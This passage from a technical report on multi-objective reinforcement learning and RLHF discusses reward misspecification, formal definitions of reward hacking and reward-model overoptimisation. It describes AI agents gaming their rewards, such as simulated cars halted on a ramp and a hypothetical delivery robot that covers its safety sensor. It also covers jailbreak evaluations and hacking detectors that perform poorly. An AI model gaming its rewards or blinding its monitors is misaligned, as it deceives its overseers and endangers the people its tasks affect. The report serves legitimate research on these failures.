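| Subtract 1 from the success reward after a failure | 20 | 0 | Not tested |
| Track average returns across all trips | 20 | Not tested | 0 |
| Choose a whole policy before each trip | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The new reward worked only because it gave the agent information about the risk of the outward leg at the right moment, and the extra stop delayed that information. Tracking averages failed in the other variant because the averages included trips on which the agent explored at random. Choosing a whole policy in advance removes local decisions and was the only reliable remedy. However, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, reaching about 3.5 billion with three actions and 20 states.

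Because that remedy avoids local decisions, its results also show how much harm noise does by itself. With a constant learning rate, its successes fell from 20, 20 and 19 to 14, 10 and 13. Thresholds make small errors serious, because a policy that succeeds 85% of the time looks acceptable if the agent overestimates its success rate by three percentage points. In one run, the policy of flying directly both ways, which succeeds only 81% of the time, briefly ranked as the best after a string of lucky trips. With a weighted sum, an error that small could reduce utility only slightly.

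Space Traders is a toy problem, and Ding and colleagues tested only one utility function. But a single toy problem is enough to show that an algorithm gives no guarantee, and they expect neural networks to add errors. They suggest the issue had attracted little attention partly because common benchmarks contain little randomness. Their result applies to value-based methods that combine SER, a non-linear utility function and random transitions, so it doesn't undermine work on weighted sums or ESR.

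Accepting random policies would also help here. An agent that teleports out and returns indirectly on 80% of trips, and takes the indirect route both ways on the rest, succeeds 88% of the time and averages 11.2 units. That is faster than the best deterministic policy, and each policy in the mixture is best for some weighted sum.

### More than four objectives

Park and Sung point out that most tests stop at four objectives, so it is unclear how well existing algorithms work with more. The number of possible trade-offs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If weights are set in steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two objectives, 286 ways for four and about 3.3 million for 16.

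Park and Sung tested 16 objectives on a simulated road junction. Each of four roads has four incoming lanes, and each lane has its own reward, based on how long its cars wait. Their method compresses the 16 rewards into four with a table of weights A:

**r**′ = A**r**

Each of the four new rewards is a weighted average of all 16 original ones. The method learns the weights during training, together with a second network that is trained to reconstruct the original rewards from the new ones, which limits the information lost. An ordinary multi-objective algorithm then learns from the four new rewards. Because every weight in these averages is positive, any policy that is optimal for a weighted sum of the new rewards is also on the original Pareto front. When Park and Sung removed the requirement that the weights be positive, the hypervolume fell to zero.

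With compression, the algorithm's hypervolume was about 38 times what it was when trained on all 16 rewards, and its sparsity was about 800 times lower. In a spacecraft-landing task with five objectives compressed to three, the hypervolume was about eight times higher. Because hypervolume multiplies gains across 16 dimensions, an improvement of about 26% in the distance from the reference point on every objective would be enough to produce the factor of 38. The averages come from only six training runs per method, because Park and Sung dropped the best and worst of eight.

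Other results suggest that the number of objectives isn't always the main difficulty. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a resource-allocation benchmark, performance stayed fairly stable up to 20 objectives, given a large enough network and enough training. Each objective depended on its own product and rose with output, so the trade-offs were unusually easy to learn. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) instead trains one general policy on all the objectives, estimates which of them benefit from training together, and adapts the policy to each group.

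After compression, the four new rewards can express only some of the possible priorities among the junction's 16 lanes, because each one combines all the lanes. A city that wanted to favour a single lane, perhaps the one outside a hospital, might find that no setting of the four remaining weights did so. The algorithm would have fixed part of the trade-off by minimising a reconstruction error, which doesn't measure how much people at the junction mind waiting.

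## What makes a per-objective reward accurate, and what errors do

Multi-objective algorithms optimize the rewards they are given, accurate or not. If the delivery robot's safety reward is wrong, keeping it separate from the speed reward gives the designer a clear choice between speed and whatever the faulty reward measures instead of safety.

A per-objective reward is accurate if it ranks behaviour on its objective as the designer would, over everything the trained policy might do. Let Vᵢ(π) be the expected return that policy π earns from the reward for objective i, and let Tᵢ(π) be how well π really serves that objective in the designer's judgement. The reward is accurate over a set of policies Π if, for every π and π′ in Π,

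Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) exactly when Tᵢ(π) > Tᵢ(π′)

The choice of Π matters because a safety sensor may rank A, B and C correctly and still rank an untried policy incorrectly. Training searches for the policies with the highest reward, so it tends to find errors that raise the reward.

Ranking the policies correctly on each objective is enough to get the Pareto front right, because dominance depends only on which policy has the higher return on each one. Distorted returns can still lead to the wrong choice from that front. Suppose a distorted safety reward gave A, B and C returns of 0, 1 and 10 instead of 0, 4 and 10. All three would keep their order and stay on the front, but B would wrongly fail a minimum safety requirement of 4. The ranking can also be wrong once the robot can mix policies. If it used A for 70% of shifts and C for 30%, its safety return would be 3 under either reward. That is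 below B's true return of 4, but the distorted reward would rank the mixture above B because it gives B only 1.

### Errors in rewards, estimates and preferences

A faulty reward is easy to confuse with other faults. The household robot that smashed a vase to protect the dog may have overestimated the risk to the dog, which is an error in its value estimate. Or the owner may not mind that risk, because a bump would only inconvenience the dog. Hayes and colleagues call this second case an error in the utility function.

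The reward can also be wrong. Suppose the penalty for hitting the dog applies whenever anything furry touches the robot's bumper, including a rug. Even if the robot predicts its penalties perfectly and weighs them exactly as its owner wishes, it could still break a vase to avoid touching a rug.

More experience helps the robot improve its value estimates, because it can compare predicted and received rewards. Talking to the owner helps with the utility function. Neither exposes a faulty reward, and better value estimates can make the robot more effective at maximizing the faulty reward. To find the fault, someone has to compare the recorded rewards with what happened in the room.

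### A formal definition of reward hacking

Researchers speak of reward hacking when optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor results by the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains a π and a π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

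Two rewards with expected returns J₁ and J₂ are an unhackable pair if no change of policy raises one return while lowering the other. This is a weaker requirement than accuracy because it allows ties. A reward that gives a good policy and a bad one the same expected return is inaccurate, but it doesn't rank the bad one higher.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen combined.

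Ignoring differences in value can also make a reward hackable. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the robot earns 1 for each room. It will then prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same reward would be unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains every stochastic policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies as equally good. The argument is simplest for agents that can pick a policy at random at the start and then follow it throughout. Such an agent can mix a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both, choosing the best with probability p. For any third policy, some value of p makes the mixture exactly as good as that policy under J₁, and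 some value does so under J₂. If the two values differed, a mixture with p halfway between them would be better than the third policy under one reward and worse under the other. For an unhackable pair, each policy's value of p must therefore be the same under both rewards, so both rank the policies identically.

This result holds even among nearly optimal policies. But for any finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite problem, some imperfect rewards are unhackable.

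Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. A single misranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never reach either one, and hackability doesn't guarantee hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan offer a more lenient definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true return below the base policy's. This matches how designers come to trust a proxy, but the correlation is no evidence that the proxy is accurate in situations the base policy never encounters.

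### Four kinds of error

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards into three types: wrong weights, a wrong measure, and measurement over too narrow a range. The paper treats a missing objective as a kind of wrong measure, but this report gives missing objectives their own row because the remedy is different.

| Error | Example from Pan and colleagues | Delivery robot | Does a vector reward repair it? |
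|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration, which causes carbon emissions | Speed counts nine times as much as safety, but the company values them equally | Yes, between objectives |
| Wrong measure | Average vehicle speed in place of commuting time | A metre of clearance in place of pedestrians' comfort | No |
| Too narrow a range | Speed measured only on highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets | A sensor that misses people behind the robot | No |
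| Missing objective | A pandemic policy that ignores political cost | No reward for being quiet at night | Only if someone adds it |

A vector reward deals with wrong weights between objectives, because the company can choose a trade-off after seeing the policies. It doesn't help with weights inside a single objective. If the safety reward adds up close passes and hard braking, the weights on those two terms are as easy to get wrong as before. A vector reward also doesn't fix the other errors, because a safety term measures the same thing whether it is a separate entry or part of a sum.

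Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each one and scored the results with a true reward withheld from the agents. Larger networks often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size.

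One of the abrupt falls occurred when the reward was average speed where cars join a highway. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also the average commute time, because the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations.

Wrong weights lowered the true reward in one case out of four, and the other types of error did so in four cases out of five. Wrong weights, the error that a vector reward repairs, were therefore the least harmful type in these experiments. But nine rewards chosen by the researchers are too few to support a general rule. Longer training on one of the other three misweighted rewards, in Riverraid, also lowered the true score. The agents were small networks from 2022, so the counts don't show how often current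 systems exploit their rewards.

The faulty reward and the true one were positively correlated in most cases, even where hacking occurred. A designer who checked the correlation early in training would often have been reassured.

The glucose simulation also shows that a reward's accuracy depends on whose goal is the standard. Pan and colleagues treated health risk as a faulty substitute for the patient's costs. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost the patient more overall. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) roughly reverses the roles in a version of the same simulation, with expected cost as the proxy and a measure of blood glucose as the true reward. Most patients presumably care about both,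 so each version is missing an objective that a reward vector with entries for health and cost would include.

### When an objective is missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when people care about several attributes of the world and the reward counts only some of them. Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue (a), the quality of engagement (b), the diversity of content (c) and the well-being of the community (d), and the true utility is a + b + c + d. Users have limited attention, which the model represents as

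a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100

Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers reward only a + b. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and no attribute can fall below 0. The table shows one path it might take.

| Stage | Attributes | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| End | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

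Optimisation first makes people better off, then leaves them worse off than at the start. The reward rises throughout, so designers who watched only the reward would have no reason to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could still give up a little of that attribute for more of a counted one. The harm depends on how low that minimum is. In the example, people end up only about two points below where they started. The loss can become arbitrarily large if an uncounted attribute can fall far enough and if moving the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. The second condition is likely to hold when further gains in each attribute bring less benefit or become harder to achieve.

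The model assumes that the attributes compete for limited resources. If driving quietly also made the delivery robot safer, leaving noise out of its reward might do no harm.

The proof covers every continuous reward that increases with each counted attribute, whether or not it is a weighted sum. Many utility functions over a vector of measured returns fit this description, so splitting an incomplete reward into separate entries doesn't avoid the problem. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, who recommend multi-objective methods for serving people with different values, accept that if a system is to serve everyone it affects, its objectives and rewards must include every aspect of the problem that any of those people considers relevant.

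One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to make the system leave unchanged the attributes that the reward omits. Any gain in the reward is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that the designer forgot to list.

The other remedy is to revise the reward as conditions change, so that it always rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of the limited resource it uses. In the example, this is 1/(2x) for an attribute at level x. Revenue and engagement start at 0.5 and the other two at about 0.07, so the designers are right to reward a + b at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1 and it is time to stop. The guarantee assumes that the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The designers must also keep judging all four attributes, even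 if they can write rewards for only two.

### A policy that covers its safety sensor

Suppose training produces a fourth policy for the delivery robot, policy D. On the first trip of each shift, the robot stops to work its rain cover loose until the cover hangs over the safety sensor. That parcel arrives late, and the sensor records a close pass before the cover blocks it. On the other nine trips, the robot drives at full speed without giving way to pedestrians, and the covered sensor detects none of them.

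| Policy | Measured returns | True returns |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| B | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| C | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| D | (9, 9) | (9, 0) |

D is really worse than A, since it is slower and no safer. But on the measured returns it dominates B, so the front now consists of A, C and D. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, D scores

9w + 9(1 − w) = 9

A scores 10w, where w is the speed weight, so it scores higher than D only if w is above 0.9. C scores 10(1 − w), so it scores higher than D only if w is below 0.1. D therefore scores highest for every w between 0.1 and 0.9.

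Non-linear rules don't help. The worst-objective rule, Nash welfare and a constraint that safety be at least 4 all select D. A strict safety-first order still selects C, but a tolerance of one point switches the robot to D, and the city would then fine the company after every shift.

The usual measures of progress would also improve. The hypervolume, measured from a reference point of (0, 0), would rise from 16 to 81. If all speed weights are equally likely, expected utility would appear to rise from 7.5 to 9.1. But people who chose policies from these figures would get an actual utility of 5.5 on average, less than if training had never found D.

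A correlation check would miss the fault too. With B as the base policy, the sensor works on every trip, so the measured and true safety rewards agree perfectly. Yet the robot's true safety return is 0 under D, compared with 4 under B.

Any rule that uses only the measured returns must treat D like a policy whose true returns are (9, 9), which would be an excellent robot. The results of multi-objective reinforcement learning therefore depend on the accuracy of its inputs. If every policy's measured return on each objective is within δ of its true return, a designer who picks the highest weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1, loses at most 2δ. Overrating the chosen policy and underrating the best one can each add up to δ to the loss. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves a related result for estimated objectives. Policies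 that are optimal for the estimates are approximately Pareto-optimal for the true objectives, with a shortfall that grows with the estimation errors. But the bound on the measurement error must hold for every policy that training might reach. The error for D is 9, so the guarantee allows a loss of 18 points on a ten-point scale.

### What separate rewards make visible

Supporters of multi-objective methods can reply that separate rewards at least make a fault like this easier to find. If the rewards were combined with equal weights, the designer would see only a score of 9, compared with 5 for A, and might take it as an improvement. With separate returns, she sees that safety rose from 0 to 9 while speed fell by only 1. She knows that careful driving is slower, so she should be suspicious of these figures, and she knows which sensor to inspect.

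This depends on somebody looking and on the error being large. If the cover slipped off halfway through each shift and the sensor recorded a safety return of 5, a policy measured at (6, 5) would look like the compromise she had hoped for. Knox and colleagues' check for missing attributes would not catch the error either, because the reward does include safety.

Automatic monitoring might help. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that flag a policy if its actions differ too much from those of a trusted one. Across five tasks, each detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one. A detector can also raise a false alarm when a policy differs from the trusted one because it is better.

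### Adding a second measure

Another reply is that a second reward can restrain an agent from exploiting the first. Suppose the city's street cameras also count careful trips, and the designer adds this count as a third return. D then earns (9, 9, 0), B earns (4, 4, 4), A earns (10, 0, 0) and C earns (0, 10, 10). The worst-objective rule now selects B, because B's lowest return is 4 and the lowest return of each of the others, including D, is 0.

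A weighted sum gives less protection than the worst-objective rule. If speed has weight w and the two safety measures share the remaining 1 − w equally, D scores 4.5 + 4.5w and still wins when w is between about 0.38 and 0.82. The extra safety measure narrows the range of weights at which D wins but doesn't eliminate it. If D also learned to avoid the streets with cameras, even the worst-objective rule could fail.

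Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found a similar partial benefit in image generators. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, they trained two versions of Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into pictures. One of their rewards was GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains what the prompt asks for, in the right arrangement. Models trained on GenEval alone often produced the right objects but simplified the composition and left out the background. When the researchers added HPS, a reward model trained on human preferences, the pictures kept the objects and had richer scenes.

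The second reward delayed the exploitation and made it milder. With enough training, the shortcuts could still dominate, and Liang and colleagues recommend stopping training early. They also tried the common remedy of penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs that reached similar rewards showed similar hacking with or without it.

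Extra rewards also slowed progress on each measure. In the main comparison, the larger model scored 0.98 on GenEval when trained on that reward alone, and 0.92 when trained on GenEval, HPS and a measure of how well pictures match their prompts. Some of that drop may be a benefit, since shortcuts can account for part of a high GenEval score.

The researchers gave the three rewards equal, fixed weights and didn't look for a Pareto front. Their result therefore supports measuring more of what people want, whether or not the designer keeps the measurements separate afterwards. During training, however, predicting each reward separately worked better than using one shared prediction, which slowed learning because the rewards had different scales.

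### Training with uncertain rewards

Training can also allow for errors in a reward. Inverse reward design treats the designer's reward as evidence about the true one. The designer probably adjusted that reward until the agent behaved well in her test environments, so it is likely to work there and may fail elsewhere. If she never tested the delivery robot with a rain cover, the robot should treat its safety reward as uncertain when something covers the sensor.

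*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) extends this idea to two sources that disagree. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest she prefers cake. She may have wanted to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in at weak moments. At least one of the inferred rewards must be wrong, so the agent should spread its belief over a wider range of rewards, keep its options open and ask when the answer matters.

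In another of their examples, an assistant must book Alice a flight. The four available flights range from a nine-hour flight for $1 to a one-hour flight for $9. Alice has asked for the shortest, but she usually buys the cheapest. Multi-objective methods already handle this kind of uncertainty about what she prefers. The prices and durations are correct, so the assistant can show her all four flights and let her choose. A covered sensor is a harder case because one of the figures the assistant would show is false.

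An agent that considers more possible rewards is more cautious but has less guidance about what to do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want their method to rely on the two sources of reward information when they lead to the same behaviour. This lets a household robot wash dishes without asking whether to use soap, but two sources with the same fault, like two safety sensors under the same rain cover, will mislead it.

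GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to give varied answers when the reward is uncertain. Their method samples several answers from the agent and several possible rewards, then scores the group of answers by the best one under each reward. If m rewards are equally likely and each has a different best answer, the optimal policy gives each of those answers with probability 1/m. Under an ordinary expected reward, a policy that always gave the same one would score just as well. Unlike the usual multi-objective set-up, the method doesn't need a fixed list of rewards. It suits a language model that offers several drafts, since a person can pick the best and ignore the rest, but it suits the delivery robot poorly because every trip affects pedestrians.

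Liu and colleagues prepare for the worst case instead. Their method considers every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under a reference policy, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. They prove that the true improvement over the reference policy is at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here g is the improvement in the proxy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Improvements are in units of standard deviations under the reference policy. If r is 0.9, g is 2 and χ² is 8, the guaranteed real improvement is about 0.93. If χ² is 40, the lower bound is about −0.82, so the same gain in the proxy no longer guarantees any real improvement. The formula applies only to policies that stay within situations the reference policy also encounters. Outside them, the true reward could be arbitrarily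 bad, which is a strong reason for the robot to avoid D if its reference policy never covers the sensor.

The researchers tested the method in five settings, including versions of three simulations that Pan and colleagues used. Its worst-case returns were better than those of ORPO, an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy but relies on a single proxy. This is unsurprising, because the new method optimises worst-case return. Its true returns remained competitive. In a test with language models, averaging over an ensemble of reward models, a common precaution, brought only a limited improvement in true reward over the reference policy.

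The method needs a value for r, and there is no principled way to choose one when the true reward is unknown. The best values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The method also needs a reference policy that people already find acceptable, because it guarantees only an improvement on that policy.

A variant of the method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. This makes the worst case less extreme, and the weights it finds show the designer which features an agent is most likely to exploit. But the variant lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features it had not received in training. In the pandemic simulation, the missing feature was political cost, which Pan and colleagues had also left out of their faulty reward.

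## Learning a single reward from human comparisons

The delivery robot's designer could also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead of writing rewards herself. RLHF trains the robot on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of its behavior. Researchers first used this method at scale on simulated robots and video games, and developers now use it to train chatbots.

### From choices to a reward

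*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* set out the procedure in 2017. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. A person marks one clip as better, calls them equally good or says that she can't compare them.
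3. A learning algorithm fits the reward model to all the answers so far.

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. A whole task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

Fitting the reward model requires a link between rewards and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

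P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The option with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1, and a 95% chance if the difference is 3. Only the difference counts, so adding 5 to every reward leaves these probabilities the same. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game in a similar way.

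Fitting uses the formula in reverse. If people prefer B to C in 73% of comparisons, the best-fitting reward for B is 1 higher than the reward for C. The reward model is usually a neural network, because it also has to score behaviour that nobody has compared. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log P for the choices people made. This value is 0.31 for a choice that the network gave a probability of 73%, and 1.31 for one that it gave 27%. The 2017 study's model also included a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

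For a chatbot, the two clips become two answers to the same prompt. Developers usually start by training the chatbot on answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons, fit a reward model r and train the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is the policy's answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref, the policy before this stage, and τ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that without the penalty, the policy may move far from π_ref and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

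Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often, and their rewards differ by 1. The best policy under this objective gives the better answer 73% of the time if τ is 1, 88% if τ is 0.5 and more than 99.9% if τ is 0.1. The developers still have to choose τ by hand.

### What comparisons save

With this method, the robot's designer does not need to write a formula for punctuality or safety. A rater who sees a pedestrian flinch at a robot two metres away can prefer the other trip, although a reward based on one metre of clearance would not penalise the robot. In the 2017 study, about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where neither is correct or incorrect but a reader can still say which is better.

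The designer also doesn't set any weights. A rater who prefers B to both A and C has made the trade-off without stating how many on-time parcels a careful trip is worth. If the other raters agree, a reward model that scores whole shifts will rank B first, which no weighted sum of speed and safety can do. A model that adds up scores for single steps, as in the 2017 study, is more limited because Skalse and Abate's theorem about scalar Markovian rewards also applies to learned rewards.

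The disadvantage is that nobody can separate the trade-off from the learned reward. If the company's priorities change, it has no weight to adjust and must collect new comparisons before retraining the robot.

### When raters disagree

Suppose half the raters care only about speed and the other half only about safety. They compare the robot's three policies as follows.

| Pair | Speed raters prefer | Safety raters prefer | Share choosing the first policy |
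|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | 50% |
| B or C | B | C | 50% |
| A or C | A | C | 50% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split means equal rewards, so the reward model scores A, B and C the same. Training on this reward doesn't push the robot away from its starting policy. Every rater has a clear favourite, but the data would look the same if they were all indifferent and chose at random. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences between raters, similarly argues that pooling scores produces a reward model for an average rater who matches no actual person.

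*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In this example, the hidden context is which kind of rater made each comparison. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to another option.

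The ranking therefore depends on which other options people see. The table shows the Borda counts when the raters also compare a fourth policy, either one worth (3, 3) or D, the policy that covers its safety sensor. The raters judge D by its true returns of (9, 0).

| Policies compared | A | B | C | Fourth policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50% | 50% | 50% | – |
| With (3, 3) | 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
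| With D | 58% | 50% | 50% | 42% |

Adding (3, 3) puts B first, because everyone prefers B to it. Adding D puts A first, because the speed raters prefer A to D and the safety raters see no difference. Nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed, and neither added policy is anyone's first choice. The designer may have settled the trade-off by accident when she picked the clips.

Raters can also gain by lying, a well-known problem with Borda voting. When the four policies include (3, 3), the speed raters could claim to prefer it to B. This would lower B's count to 50%, the same as A's.

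Comparisons also record which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose 80% of users are well off, and that including the information lowers each of these users' utility by 1 point and raises each poorer student's by 10. Including it then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

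Asking for numerical scores would preserve this information, but it would also give people with extreme views more influence. Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. They also show that the learned ranking does match the average utilities if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. This assumption is reasonable when the variation comes from careless mistakes, but not when it comes from people wanting different things.

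### A chatbot with two goals

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. In half the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

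| Comparisons used | Model scored the harmful answer higher | Model agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but it scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks, about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness. Dangerous instructions are often more "helpful" than a refusal, and a single score can't show that an answer does well on one goal and badly on the other.

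Their remedy is to predict a range of utilities for each answer instead of one number. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at 0. A wide range of scores for an answer suggests that hidden context matters for it, and a cautious developer can score each answer by the low end of its range. With another version of the method, cautious scoring reduced the share of jailbreaks for which the model preferred the harmful answer from 32.1%, which was worse than for the ordinary combined model, to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness with cautious scoring was 66.2%.

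The remedy would not help with A, B and C alone. When every pair splits evenly, the formula makes the three means equal but leaves the standard deviations undetermined. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the general result that pairwise choices can't reveal how many types of rater there are or what each type wants, and that researchers need rankings of at least three options to learn either. If each of the robot's raters ranked all three policies, the designer would see only two orders, A–B–C and C–B–A, and would know that she had two groups.

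Human raters often disagree. In one set of judgements examined in *Whose Gold?* (2026), two experts rating the same item gave different answers 50.1% of the time. With only two experts per item, the "majority" label for about half the items depends on how the researchers break ties.

A single rater who cares about both speed and safety may also be unable to choose between A and C. The 2017 study recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs that the rater couldn't compare. Half votes push the rewards of A and C together, while leaving the pair out removes the evidence that the choice was hard. If people can decide only easy pairs, such as B against (3, 3), the remaining data don't determine how the reward model should weigh speed against safety. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* calls leaving out such pairs a common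 workaround and objects that these pairs show where objectives conflict.

### Training too hard on a learned reward

Even when raters agree, a reward model is only a proxy for their judgement. Overoptimisation means training against a proxy past the point where raising its score still improves the result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they called the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of the labels.

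They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and return to its starting level when d is 5. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

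Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance. Penalizing drift from the starting policy didn't raise the gold score reached at a given distance from that policy. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random errors alone can't explain why the gold score falls. If a proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any gain in the proxy is real on average, so the gold score still rises, but more slowly than the proxy. It falls only if the errors favour particular kinds of bad answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same error to every answer's score does no harm.

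Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this still leads to overoptimisation, with the quality of answers following the same formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

More recent studies confirm that proxies overstate progress but differ on whether quality collapses. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), between 41% and 66% of the final gain in the proxy had no matching gain in the gold reward, which levelled off instead of falling. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The gold score of a model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a different medical test after about 240 training steps, then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%. On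 science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. These rewards didn't come from comparisons, so overoptimisation isn't limited to the Bradley-Terry model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed divergence from the starting policy and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average improvement is at most

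σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The developers should therefore let K grow roughly with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

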